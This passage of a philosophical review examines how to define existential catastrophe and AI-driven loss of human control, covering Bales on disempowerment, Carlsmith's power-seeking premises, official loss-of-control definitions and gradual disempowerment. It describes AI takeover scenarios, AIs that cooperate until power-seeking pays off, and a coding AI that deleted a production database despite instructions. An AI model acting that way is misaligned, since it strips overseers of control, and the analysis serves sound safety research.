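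Whether something counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how one divides history into events. Suppose the danger of war appears first and cuts expected value from 100 to 50, and the takeover then cuts it from 50 to 30. The formula requires a loss of more than half, but the first loss is exactly half and the second is 40%. Neither event is an existential catastrophe, although together they destroy 70% of the expected value. Treating the whole sequence as one event would solve this, but the formula has no rule for when to do so, and a slow decline could consist of hundreds of small steps.

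Different evaluators can disagree in the same way. Two people might agree about the rulers and what they will do, but only one knew that war was likely. That person's baseline is 50 and the other's is 100, so they disagree about whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. Greaves accepts that verdicts are relative to an evaluator and doesn't try to settle who the evaluator should be. It could be the speaker, or perhaps humanity as a whole.

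Carlsmith suggests a firmer standard. Someone who gives a 50% probability that an event would be an existential catastrophe should mean something like a 50% chance that they would be confident of this after thinking for six months, rather than just report uncertainty about their own present opinions.

Linch (2021) asked Effective Altruism Forum users for a more precise definition, and one answer in *How would you define existential risk* takes a similar approach. It uses the expectations of an imaginary, knowledgeable observer of human civilisation, so that it doesn't count as a catastrophe when ordinary people learn something new. But the observer mustn't know enough to predict the whole future, because then nothing could change their expectations. Deterministic physics causes the same problem for objective chances.

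### Where to set the threshold

According to the same forum answer, the problem with using fractions at all is that after one existential catastrophe, so little expected value may remain that a trivial further loss is a large fraction of it. If the expected value of humanity's future has fallen from 100 to 0.1, an event that lowers it by another 0.06 is an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold. The answer suggests that a precise definition would need something more like a fall of at least one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread. That would exclude many trivial losses, but if a good future were almost certain, the spread would be tiny and a small loss could still count.

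The size of α is also somewhat arbitrary. Greaves replies that the ordinary concept is vague in the same way, so the definition's threshold should be vague too. In the same forum discussion, Michael Aird doubts that people's estimates would change much if the threshold were 75% instead of 99%. He may be right if nearly all the bad futures are close to worthless, but α matters more if middling futures are more likely. For example, the takeover in the illustration reduces expected value by 70% from the higher baseline, so it counts as an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 75%.

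For choosing what to do, it may be possible to avoid a threshold of this kind. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the effect of an action into two parts. Its existential impact comes from changing the probability of existential catastrophe, and its trajectory impact comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. For the world government that removes a 1% risk of extinction but makes the future 5% worse, the two parts are

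(1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1

and

1 × (95 − 100) = −5.

The total is −4, the same as the difference between the expected values of 95 and 99 worked out earlier. Changing the threshold moves losses between the parts but doesn't change the total. The paper recommends attention to all "grand challenges", which it defines as events where the surrounding decisions change expected value by at least 0.1%. This threshold is also arbitrary, but it is low enough to include a loss of 5%. The forum answer would go further, dropping the line between existential risks and everything else and having people talk directly about expected value.

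### Short disasters and permanent losses

Cotton-Barratt and Ord left permanence out of their definition, but Greaves restores it in the version she prefers. She motivates this with a deliberately unrealistic case called *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates an astronomical number of people, more than the expected number who will ever live after 2200, and tortures them all without relief for their entire lives. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 everything returns to normal.

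If the sadist has enough victims, this destroys as much expected value as extinction would, so it is an existential catastrophe under a definition with no permanence condition. Yet humanity still has its whole future after 2200. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time, and the area under the curve is the total value. Extinction cuts the curve off. The sadist adds one huge downward spike and leaves the rest of the curve unchanged, but this can reduce the total area by as much as extinction does.

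To exclude the spike, "permanent" needs a careful definition. In one sense this loss is permanent too, because nobody can undo the torture, so the total value from the 2020s onwards stays low forever. In a footnote, Greaves gives another sense, in which a loss is permanent if, for every later date, a large fraction of the value of the future from that date onwards is gone. The spike fails this test because the sadist doesn't reduce the value of the future from 2200 onwards. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling still qualifies as permanent if, for every later date, it greatly lowers the expected value of what follows.

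Greaves defends the condition on practical grounds. None of the real-world dangers that worry people resembles the spike, so excluding it keeps attention on the dangers that matter. But "existential catastrophe" then no longer covers everything as bad as extinction, even though someone who could stop the sadist would have just as much reason to do so as before.

Vasco Grilo, in a forum commentary on Greaves's paper, welcomes the word "permanent" for another reason. If humans died out and another intelligent, sentient species later evolved on Earth, the loss might be only temporary. Grilo puts the chance that a repeat of the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs would be an existential catastrophe at just 0.05%. The figure comes from the formula

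e^(−1,000 / 132) ≈ 0.0005,

which is the probability of waiting a billion years for something that takes 132 million years on average. Grilo also expects the new species to be roughly as good as humans. Both assumptions are very uncertain, and the answer is sensitive to the first. If the average wait were a billion years, the same formula would give 37%.

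## Defining catastrophe by who ends up in control

Every value-based definition needs some estimate of how good the future would have been, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on who is running the world. An agent-based definition doesn't need this estimate. Under the pure form of this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently takes control of the long-run future away from humans, however well things go afterwards.

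### Control as the catastrophe, or as a sign of one

A definition of existential catastrophe can treat loss of human control as what makes an outcome a catastrophe, or as a sign that most of the future's value will probably be lost. One way to tell which an author means is to imagine that humans permanently lose control but the future goes very well, as when flourishing AIs replace humans by force. An author who treats loss of control only as a sign should conclude that no catastrophe occurred.

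By this test, most authors treat loss of control as a sign of catastrophe. Carlsmith does, since he needs a separate premise to get from disempowerment to catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* defines permanent disempowerment purely by control: humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and any realistic way to regain it, though it may remain numerous and rich. But the paper counts this as existential only if it also drastically curtails humanity's potential. The paper is inconsistent here, because its formula for the overall existential event includes permanent loss of agency with no further condition.

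Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) also switch between the two uses of the term in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. They introduce existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, citing Ord, and two sentences later describe it as the point where humanity "loses control over its future in an absolute sense", without arguing that these are the same. The second wording is agent-based if taken literally, but it is probably a loose paraphrase. In the events they have in mind, humanity dies out, so it loses its potential and its control together.

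In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales analyses what disempowerment is and mostly sets aside whether it is bad. He does not define catastrophe by lost value or by who ends up in control. In a footnote, he points out that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a society losing democratic control.

Greaves calls a definition "purely descriptive" if it uses no evaluative concepts. In 2023 she found that the only existing definitions of existential catastrophe that met this standard were based on extinction. A definition based on human control would be an obvious way to meet it, so its absence from her survey suggests that nobody had seriously proposed one. Anyone defending such a definition therefore has to work out most of the details from scratch.

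### Four choices

"Humans permanently lose control" leaves open whose control counts, what control is, how much of it must go, and for how long.

The choice of whose control counts has the largest effect on the verdicts. If it is enough that *any* humans remain in control, the permanent human dictatorship is not an existential catastrophe, because the dictators are human. If *nearly all* humans must keep a share of control, it is an existential catastrophe as soon as it becomes permanent. Anyone who wants to define catastrophe by human control and thinks a permanent global tyranny qualifies has to choose the "nearly all" version.

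One difficulty with that version is that most people today have almost no say in what happens in the long run, so it isn't obvious what they would be losing. Chin and colleagues mention a similar objection, that we never had control and so can't lose it. The best reply is probably that people hold control together. A single voter has almost no influence, but an electorate can remove a government, and even a dictator has so far needed soldiers and taxpayers who might refuse to cooperate.

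Under a broader version, there is no catastrophe as long as humans *or any heirs they choose* are in control. The chosen handover to flourishing AIs is then not a catastrophe, but the forced replacement still is, even though both end with identical civilisations. This version needs a rule about what counts as choosing, because a handover also binds people born after it. In a footnote, Bales raises the possibility that humans might make a plan that AI systems carry out after humanity has died out, in which case humanity would in a sense still be directing civilisation. If this counts as control, humanity could stay in control even after going extinct.

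| Is it an existential catastrophe? | Any humans must keep control | Nearly all humans must keep control | Nearly all humans, or heirs they choose, must keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Permanent human dictatorship** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Comfortable disempowerment** | Yes | Yes | Depends on whether people chose it |
| **Forced replacement by flourishing AIs** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Chosen handover to flourishing AIs** | Yes | Yes | No |

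Control could mean holding resources, making decisions, or being able to reverse decisions. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans in this future have lost control of nearly all resources, but they may have lost none of their control over decisions about their own society.

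Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, provided the goal is not a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because the sun would rise anyway. Similarly, if AI systems would keep people fed and safe whatever those people did, people would not control whether they were fed and safe. People can therefore get what they want without having control, and comfortable disempowerment is a loss of control even if nobody ever goes without.

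If control includes the power to reverse earlier decisions, then later generations also lose control when their ancestors freely lock in poor values, because they can't undo that choice. But no other agent gains control over them, so the question of who ended up in control has no good answer.

Setting a threshold is harder for control than for value, because control is not easily divided into shares. In a world assembly that decides everything by majority vote, humans could hold 49% of the votes and have almost no power if AI systems held the other 51% and always voted together. If humans had a veto over irreversible decisions, they could hold 1% of the votes and still have the control that matters most. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* represents human agency as a number between 0 and 1, but states that the scale is not calibrated and does not specify how influence is distributed among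 people.

The loss of control presumably has to be permanent, since hardly anyone would call it an existential catastrophe if AI systems ran the world for fifty years and then gave it back. But if an AI regime has a 1% chance of falling, it is unclear whether the loss counts as permanent. Bostrom's word "permanent" raised the same problem for the dictatorship with a slight chance of escape, and defining catastrophe by control instead of value doesn't solve it. A defender could say that recovery only has to be very unlikely. That seems sensible, but it brings back the argument about whose probabilities to use.

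*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes a useful distinction between how much influence people have now and how likely they are to lose it for good. An occupied country may have little influence today but good prospects of liberation. A country that has just put its army under AI systems it can't switch off may still make all its own decisions this year, but be much more likely to lose its influence permanently.

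### Power over people and power to do things

Much of the worry about control assumes that if AI systems become powerful, humans must become powerless. Bales argues that this assumption conflates two meanings of "power".

*Power-over* is the ability to get someone to do what they otherwise wouldn't. It isn't always bad for the person subject to it. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where, with their consent and for the sake of their careers. He calls illegitimate power-over **domination**. He mostly leaves open the hard question of what makes it illegitimate, though one factor is whether the powerful party can ignore the other's interests. Some philosophers think the ability to control people in this way counts as domination even if nobody uses it, but Bales concentrates on cases where someone does.

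*Power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming relationships and finding meaning. He calls the loss of this capacity **incapacitation**.

Bales adds a form of disempowerment that concerns humanity as a whole, **disenfranchisement**, which is the loss of human influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. On his account, humanity still has this influence if people largely settle those decisions, whether by a worldwide vote or by one person's orders. One human dictator is therefore enough to keep humanity from being fully disenfranchised, which matches the "any humans" version of the definition.

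These three losses can occur separately:

- Under a permanent human dictatorship, most people suffer domination and probably incapacitation, but humanity isn't disenfranchised.
- In comfortable disempowerment, humanity is disenfranchised, but people can still build good lives. Whether the AIs also dominate them depends on whether it is enough to have illegitimate power without using it.
- In the future where humans keep Earth and AIs take the galaxy, humans are neither dominated nor incapacitated, but they have no say in most of what civilisation does.

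An agent-based definition of existential catastrophe would most naturally use disenfranchisement because, unlike domination and incapacitation, it is about the direction of civilisation. The problem for defenders of this definition is that it leaves out domination and incapacitation, which are mostly what people find horrifying about a permanent tyranny.

Bales also shows why AI power need not come at human expense. Illegitimate power-over always has a loser, because it involves dominating someone. But one person can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who cures cancer can do more with the wealth she gains, and her patients can do more too. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is about power-to, since money, technology and resources help with almost any goal. It doesn't directly follow that humans will lose anything.

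The argument needs extra steps, and Bales supplies two. AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour, or to stop people from switching them off. This works best if the systems are in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are capable enough to overpower humans but could still benefit from human work or be threatened by human resistance. It also works best if force is more effective than trade, which isn't obvious. War is risky even for the side that wins, and paying people might be cheaper.

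Alternatively, AI systems might take resources that humans need. This could happen without a Goldilocks zone, because a system can use up everything around it even if its goals have nothing to do with what people do. But some systems would need what Bales calls broadly-scoped goals, which cover huge scales and long periods and are never fully satisfied. A system whose only goal is to give advice on one stock trade in the next minute, for example, has little use for vast resources.

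Bales concludes that radical disempowerment is fairly likely if AI systems are vastly more capable than people and pursue such goals without limit. He considers the arguments for those assumptions speculative and the question unsettled. He also assumes that the AIs' goals don't include respect for human flourishing, so his analysis can't establish how bad disempowerment would be if the AIs did care about people. That is the case where the value-based and agent-based definitions are most likely to conflict.

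On the galaxy case, Bales finds it hard to separate what to call the outcome from whether it is bad. He thinks it is more reasonable to call it disempowerment the more undesirable it is, and he would consider, among other things, whether the AIs build a morally desirable civilisation. This is awkward for anyone who wants a purely descriptive definition, because if people decide what counts as disempowerment partly by how well the future goes, the definition still depends on value.

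### What official definitions mean by "loss of control"

Official documents on AI risk usually define "loss of control" rather than existential catastrophe, and their definitions vary widely. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, quotes an AI policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". The paper points out that a chatbot getting past one of its safety restrictions is technically a loss of control.

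The best-known definition is in the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts. The 2025 edition referred to AI systems outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* changed the second part to "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording is clearer about a case where everyone knows how to regain control but would have to, for example, shut down the world's data centres for a year to do it. The 2026 wording counts this as loss of control even though a clear path exists.

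The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that the consequences of losing control "would not necessarily be catastrophic". It compares the situation to computer viruses, which have long been able to spread almost irreversibly without causing the internet to collapse. It adds that general-purpose AI could cause a catastrophe without any loss of control. The 2026 edition makes the milder claim that loss-of-control scenarios "vary in their severity", and notes that some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human marginalisation or extinction.

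The virus analogy shows that something can be impossible to recall without being a disaster, but it is less reassuring about a system that can make plans. An ordinary virus doesn't steer the economy or defend itself against a change of government, and those are the abilities that make people worry about losing control of the long-run future.

The 2026 report distinguishes *active* loss of control, where AI systems undermine human oversight, from *passive* loss of control, where people rely on AI so heavily that they stop exercising control. Its section on loss of control covers the active kind. Comfortable disempowerment could easily happen passively, through the gradual process Kulveit and colleagues describe, and that section would then mostly not cover it.

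*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the 2026 definition because it supposedly limits the term to scenarios that pose catastrophic or existential risk. But the paper acknowledges in a footnote that even irreversible scenarios "will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe", although they would be locked in indefinitely. Both statements can be true, since a situation can carry a risk of catastrophe without ending in one, but they mean that even under this definition, permanent loss of control is different from catastrophe.

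The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses a much broader sense of losing control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the code as covering risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues say this has arguably already happened, citing an AI coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told not to change anything. The company had lost control of the model in the code's sense, but not in a way that matters for humanity's future.

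Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough to compare. They sorted these into three categories by severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). *Deviation* causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. *Bounded* loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. *Strict* loss of control is as severe and permanent as an event can be, such as human extinction.

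They measured both severity and persistence by economic cost, on a logarithmic scale where 100 stands for $550 trillion. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is a cost of about $1.4 billion, adapted from a US government threshold for national-level events. On their scale this comes to

100 × log(1.4 × 10⁹) / log(5.5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 62.

This may be useful to a government preparing for emergencies, but it can't help much in defining existential catastrophe. Economic cost measures lost value, so an AI takeover that left everyone rich would count as only a small loss, even if it were complete and permanent. Stix and colleagues also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, and they count only scenarios with negative outcomes. The chart therefore omits comfortable disempowerment and flourishing successors, the cases on which the rival definitions are most likely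 to disagree.

Chin and colleagues draw what is probably the most useful distinction, between losing control of *AI systems* and losing control of *outcomes that people care about*. Most definitions concern the first, and writers often assume that it leads to the second without explaining how. In their account, controlling outcomes requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. They need enough capacity to deal with obstacles. And the parts of the system they rely on must be working toward roughly the same goals.

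Control can fail at any of these points. A parliament that no longer understands what its AI-run ministries are doing has lost the ability to sense, even if it keeps all its legal powers. AI-generated fake evidence can overwhelm courts even if no AI is trying to control them. Humanity might also have no direct control over some AI system but still control its own food supply, its laws and the other things it cares about. Control of outcomes is surely what matters for existential catastrophe, since an AI that ignored all instructions would do no harm if it only ever played chess against itself on one laptop.

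Chin and colleagues also point out that people have long been losing control in their broad sense of the term, and that things far less capable than superintelligence can cause it. An agent-based definition must therefore refer specifically to control over civilisation's general direction. Otherwise, ordinary losses of control, such as failed government projects, would count as existential catastrophes.

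### A proposal about "agential risks"

A short post in *tankrede's shortform* on the Effective Altruism Forum comes closest to an explicit agent-based category. It proposes dividing existential risks into extinction risks and "agential risks". In extinction risks, the human share of total value falls to zero. In agential risks, humans may keep a larger share, but misaligned agents hold far more, and humans have little to gain from trading with them. These agents could be AIs, aliens or institutions.

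This proposal is a hybrid, because it depends on both how much value there is and who holds it. If holding value means possessing useful resources, the proposal is about control. If it means living lives that are good in themselves, then a civilisation of happy AIs holds an enormous amount of value, and it is hard to see why that should be a catastrophe just because humans hold less.

Using shares also has the odd effect of classifying two outcomes differently even when humans end up with the same amount in both. Suppose the universe could contain 100 units of value and humans end up with 10. If misaligned AIs hold the other 90, an agential risk has come true. If nobody ever uses the other 90, it hasn't, because humans hold everything that anyone holds and no misaligned agent dominates them. A value-based definition would treat the waste as just as bad for humanity, and perhaps worse overall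 if the AIs' lives would have been worth living.

A few sentences in a forum post show that someone has thought of sorting catastrophes by who holds the value, but not that a school of thought exists. The post is also presented as a more detailed version of Ord's definition, not a replacement for it. The name could cause confusion too, because "agential risk" has an older use, for dangers from people who might cause a disaster deliberately or by mistake.

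### The case for an agent-based definition

One argument for this definition is that people can observe who commands the army, who owns the factories, and whether an election can still change the government, whereas nobody can measure the value of the next billion years. It may also be possible to measure power without deciding what people should use it for. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring people's power by their ability to bring about a wide range of conditions that they *might* want. Researchers could use this measure to tell whether a monk or a billionaire had lost power without judging how either should live.

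The kind of control that matters here is often hard to see. A coup is visible, but *Signals in the Noise* describes loss of control that builds up through drift, dependency and the gradual displacement of people from the systems that govern their lives. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) similarly argues that many AI risks could compound over time into an existential catastrophe. There may then be no day when an observer could see control change hands, and elections might look normal if AI systems were hiding their influence.

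Attempts to measure control also tend to reintroduce value judgments. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants. Its definition refers to whether people act on their *authentic* values, so a researcher has to judge which of someone's values are really their own. Privacy restrictions also limited the study to single chat transcripts. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* avoids judging people's goals, but it still has to combine the power of many people over time into a "fair" total, and people disagree about what is fair. Its measure also depends on a model of how humans behave.

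Even so, an agent-based definition is easier to apply. To estimate how much value a takeover would destroy, you usually need to know who would be in control, for how long, what they would do, and how good that would be. An agent-based definition leaves out the last two, which are most of the reason a takeover matters.

The defender also argues that people with different values can accept this definition. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a libertarian may never agree on what the best future looks like, but each can agree not to let anyone permanently displace them. Roughly as with a constitution, people can often agree on who decides without agreeing on what to decide.

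The three might agree about hostile AIs but disagree about whether rule by a small human elite counts as displacement, because they never settled whose control they meant. Anyone who shares Greaves's view that intelligent, sentient AIs could replace humans without catastrophe has no reason to accept a definition that makes every such replacement a catastrophe. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's observation that self-control is usually good, but control over others can amount to slavery. If some future AIs are moral patients, permanent human control over them might make the future worse.

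Greaves doubts that descriptive definitions have much advantage here. With a descriptive definition, people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, while with a definition based on lost value, they agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events qualify. She doesn't think either disagreement is clearly easier to work with. A shared list of events would at least let people count the same things, but someone who thinks half the events on the list are harmless won't do much to prevent them.

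The strongest argument for caring about control is that whoever keeps it can correct mistakes. People in control of their future tolerated slavery for thousands of years before abolishing it. Present-day morality presumably contains errors as serious, and nobody knows for certain what they are. If humans keep the power to change course, they may find and fix those errors, whereas a permanent handover of power would make their future depend entirely on having got the handover right.

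Some invented numbers show how much this argument can support. Suppose a future under AI control would be worth 60, fixed forever. A future under human control would be worth 40 if it carried on as it is, but people have some probability *q* of correcting their mistakes and reaching a future worth 100. Keeping control then has an expected value of

100*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 60*q*,

which is more than 60 if *q* is greater than one third. So it can be right to keep control even when the AIs would do better than humans are doing now.

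But people can also use control to make things worse. Let *q* be 40%, and add a 20% chance that humans ruin everything and end up with a future worth 0. The expected value of keeping control is now

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 40 = 56,

and the AI future is better. Being able to correct mistakes isn't the same as correcting them. Greaves's objection to measuring potential by humanity's best possible course applies here too, since people may well not take it. Nor are humans the only beings who could correct mistakes. An AI civilisation that cared about getting things right might do it faster, in which case its future wouldn't be fixed at 60 either.

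A defender could reply that all these probabilities are guesses, and that keeping control is a sensible precaution when you can't tell whether the guesses are any good. That is a fair reason to be very reluctant to give up control. But it depends on what control is likely to lead to, so it supports treating loss of control as a sign of lost value. A defender of the pure definition would have to call the loss of control an existential catastrophe even if *q* were zero and everyone knew that humans would never use their control well.

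## Disempowerment: whether losing control means losing the future's value

If people should keep control because they can correct their mistakes, then loss of control is a sign that the future will go badly. The reliability of that sign depends on what AI systems would do with the world once they controlled it. Most writing about AI risk skips this step from losing control to losing value, but *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* states it as a separate premise.

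Carlsmith's argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. First, it will become possible to build AI systems that make plans, understand their situation and outperform people at tasks that bring power, such as science and strategy. Second, there will be strong incentives to build them. Third, building systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder than building systems that do seek it but still look worth deploying. Fourth, some deployed systems will seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, this would be an existential catastrophe.

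In April 2021 Carlsmith gave these premises probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. The first five multiply to

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 ≈ 5.4%,

which is the probability of permanent disempowerment. Under a pure agent-based definition, that is already the probability of existential catastrophe. A value-based definition needs the final premise as well, and including it gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, but he gave no new figure for the final premise, which he said he hadn't thought about very much.

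The two definitions give almost the same probability here only because Carlsmith was so confident in his final premise. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put his premises to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Their median probability for the final premise was 40%, Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Combining that figure with Carlsmith's own probabilities for the other five premises lowers the probability of existential catastrophe to 2.2%, while the probability of disempowerment stays at 5.4%. He was reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on this premise because he thinks it is largely a matter of philosophy and ethics.

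Reviewers of Carlsmith's report disagreed about the premise too. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave it 50%, because he thought AIs that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, and perhaps better values than humans have. The philosopher David Thorstad gave it 98%, so he was nearly certain that an AI takeover would be a catastrophe, even though he put the chance of the whole scenario at about one in five million.

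The premise covers only *unintentional* disempowerment. Carlsmith thinks that sharing power with AIs may eventually be right, especially if they are conscious and cooperative, and he denies that humans have a deep right to power over them. He wants people to share power knowingly, not have AIs force them to. But whether anyone chose an outcome doesn't by itself change how good the resulting civilisation is. On a value-based definition, the lack of choice matters mainly as evidence about what kind of AI ended up in charge.

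### Three ways the premise could be false

Carlsmith argues against the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to want the same good things, much as they come to agree about arithmetic. He gives the example of an AI built to lose at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing. It might learn exactly what people mean by "good" without caring about it.

That seems right as a reply to the idea that moral truth motivates any mind that understands it. But in a footnote Carlsmith allows for a weaker kind of convergence. Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its ultimate goals could be. The thesis concerns what is possible, so the minds people actually build could still tend strongly towards certain goals.

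Intelligent agents might also learn to treat others decently because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, though he isn't reassured, because intelligent humans have committed atrocities. Cooperation is also most useful between parties who need something from each other, and an AI far more powerful than humans might need nothing from them.

The premise could also fail because the AIs are partly aligned. Carlsmith mentions this possibility but doesn't pursue it. Elsewhere in the report, he allows that developers might remove an AI's worst tendencies, such as a willingness to harm people directly, but leave it seeking power in ways nobody intended. Bales similarly suggests that imperfect control over an AI's goals might be enough to ensure minimal respect for humans.

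Minimal respect would be very good for the people alive at the time, but it might not save much of the future's value. Suppose an AI leaves humans the solar system and uses the rest of the Milky Way, which has more than 100 billion stars, for something worthless. If value grows in proportion to resources, nearly all of it is lost even though the AI never hurt anyone, but hardly any is lost if what matters is that humanity survives and does well. On the first view, the AI has to want to do something good with everything else as well as be considerate towards humans.

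Finally, the AIs might have valuable experiences of their own, whatever their goals. An AI, or a trillion copies of it, could spend a billion years enjoying a pointless project. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters could regard this as a splendid future, but someone who also cares about friendship, knowledge or beauty would probably see it as mostly waste.

But conscious AIs wouldn't necessarily have good lives, and AIs that can enjoy things can presumably suffer too. Carlsmith writes that we have very little idea how to identify which artificial systems deserve moral concern. He adds that an AI can deserve moral concern and still be willing to harm people to get power. Neither point rules out a future full of contented AIs, so this part of his 95% rests on judgement more than argument.

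### What good behaviour in training can show

Partial alignment looks more likely if training gives AI systems values that hold in new situations. Evidence that training does this would be encouraging, but it would be less relevant to the final premise than one might expect.

Carlsmith notes that an AI with long-term goals could keep cooperating long after deployment and seek power openly only once that was worth the risk. No developer can test what an AI would do if nobody could stop it, because the test would require giving it that much power.

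The other difficulty is that the premise concerns only the AIs that took over, and they are unlikely to be typical. To see how much this matters, suppose that training works nine times out of ten, so that 90% of the AIs capable of seizing the world have good values and 10% have bad ones. Suppose also that 1% of the good ones would seize it against people's wishes, compared with 50% of the bad ones. Among AIs that do seize control, the share with bad values is

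(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.05 / 0.059 ≈ 85%.

A developer could therefore be right that its training usually works even if Carlsmith is right that a takeover would probably be a disaster. With these invented numbers, better training mostly makes a takeover less likely and does much less to improve the future that follows one.

This reasoning assumes that the AIs seized control. If they acquire it without trying, because people hand them one job after another, the AIs in charge will be much like the ones people ordinarily use, so ordinary results about training will be far more relevant. A new worry would be that AIs could each serve their users faithfully and still together produce a civilisation that serves nobody's interests.

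### How people could lose control without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment that economies, states and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to function. In their view, AI removes that need, and with it much of the pressure to serve human interests.

The economic step is the most familiar. Businesses pay wages because they need workers. Economists reply that there will always be something worth paying humans to do, even if machines are better at everything. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of the paper, accepts this in principle, but argues in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that employing people could be more trouble than their work is worth. Hardly any company wants to hire twelve-year-olds, for example, even at a dollar an hour. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds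 that machines might eventually do any job for less than it costs to feed a person.

States depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries largely because freedom and private property were the best way to achieve growth. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. A state that lived off taxes on AI profits would have little reason to care whether its citizens had any representation. Those citizens, with government payments to live on and plenty of free time, would have good reason to campaign for a larger share. Rulers might come to see them mainly as a source of instability.

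Culture is the least obvious part of the argument. In the past, groups with harmful enough customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. AIs could develop ideas and norms among themselves and pass them on to people, and these could spread even if they were bad for humans.

Companies that replace workers with AI would gain money to influence politics and public opinion. This would make it harder to use one of these areas to defend another, for example by voting for laws that protect jobs. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, the conference version of the paper, adds that people who resist the pressure to automate will eventually be replaced by those who don't. It concludes that the loss of human influence could be effectively irreversible. Since human flourishing takes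 a lot of resources, the process could even end in extinction.

One objection is that people will own the AIs, so the profits will go to people. Duvenaud compares such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who held land and political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth. Ownership has value only while other people respect it. He admits that this part of the story is fuzzy, and that humans might keep a small income forever.

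Another objection is that trustworthy AI advisers would see the problem coming and warn everyone. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but worries that people can all see a disaster approaching and still fail to coordinate, as they arguably did before the First World War. Governments might also refuse to let citizens have AIs that would help them organise against the government.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that several accounts of this kind assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose their influence. But mass unemployment and political conflict could disrupt the supply of chips and electricity, and the process might then stall while people could still reverse it.

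The argument may also exaggerate how much people's treatment depends on their being needed. Rich countries support many people who will never work again, partly out of decency. But the voters and taxpayers who insist on this support are still needed themselves, so nobody has yet seen how long decency lasts when the people who rely on it have nothing to bargain with.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

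Chin and colleagues note that Kulveit's paper allows for both relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, humans hold a shrinking share of wealth and influence, although they may be far richer than anyone is today. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes, and may struggle to meet their basic needs.

In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett asks whether a gradual and peaceful loss of power might be good from an impartial point of view. He gives the example of the aristocracy, which lost influence because of industrialisation. Hardly anyone now thinks this was bad.

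The comparison to the aristocrats' decline works up to a point, since a group can lose its dominance without any loss to the world. But the people who gained from that decline were humans, whose lives obviously mattered. Barnett's conclusion about AI holds only if the AIs' lives matter too, or if the AIs at least do something worthwhile.

Relative disempowerment may also become absolute. Duvenaud expects that people could live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy grows, but that growth would eventually make something scarce, perhaps land or energy. An acre that supports ten or a hundred humans might instead support millions of virtual beings, and keeping it for the humans would start to look selfish.

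Wiblin objects that the Earth holds a negligible share of the universe's resources, so AIs could leave it to humans while giving up almost nothing. Duvenaud responds by comparing humans to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the jungle, but without one, someone living at its edge will always want a little more room. On this view, humans stay comfortable only if strong global coordination arrives while they still have some influence over it. Duvenaud also warns that bad coordination could lock in a bad outcome.

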